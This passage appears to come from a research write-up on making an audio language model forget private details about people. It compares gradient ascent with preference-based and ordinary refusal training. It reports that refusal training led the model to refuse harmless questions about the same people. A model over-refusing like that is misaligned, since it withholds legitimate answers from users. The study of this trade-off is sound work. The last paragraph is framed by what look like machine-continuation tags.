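| Preference training toward refusals | 8.6 | 53.7 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary training toward refusals | 7.9 | 43.7 | 63.7 |

Gradient ascent worked best, despite its poor record on other models. Liu used a very low learning rate and trained only 0.14% of the weights, which probably helped. The stopping point still mattered a great deal, since ten more passes cut private answers to 1.0% but also cut harmless answers to 37.0%. Refusal training made the model refuse harmless questions about the same people too. The general audio score hardly changed with any method, so the damage would not have been visible from that score alone.

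Liu didn't test typed questions. Forgetting often transfers poorly between text and pictures, so a model that no longer outputs a phone number when asked aloud might still output it when someone types the question.
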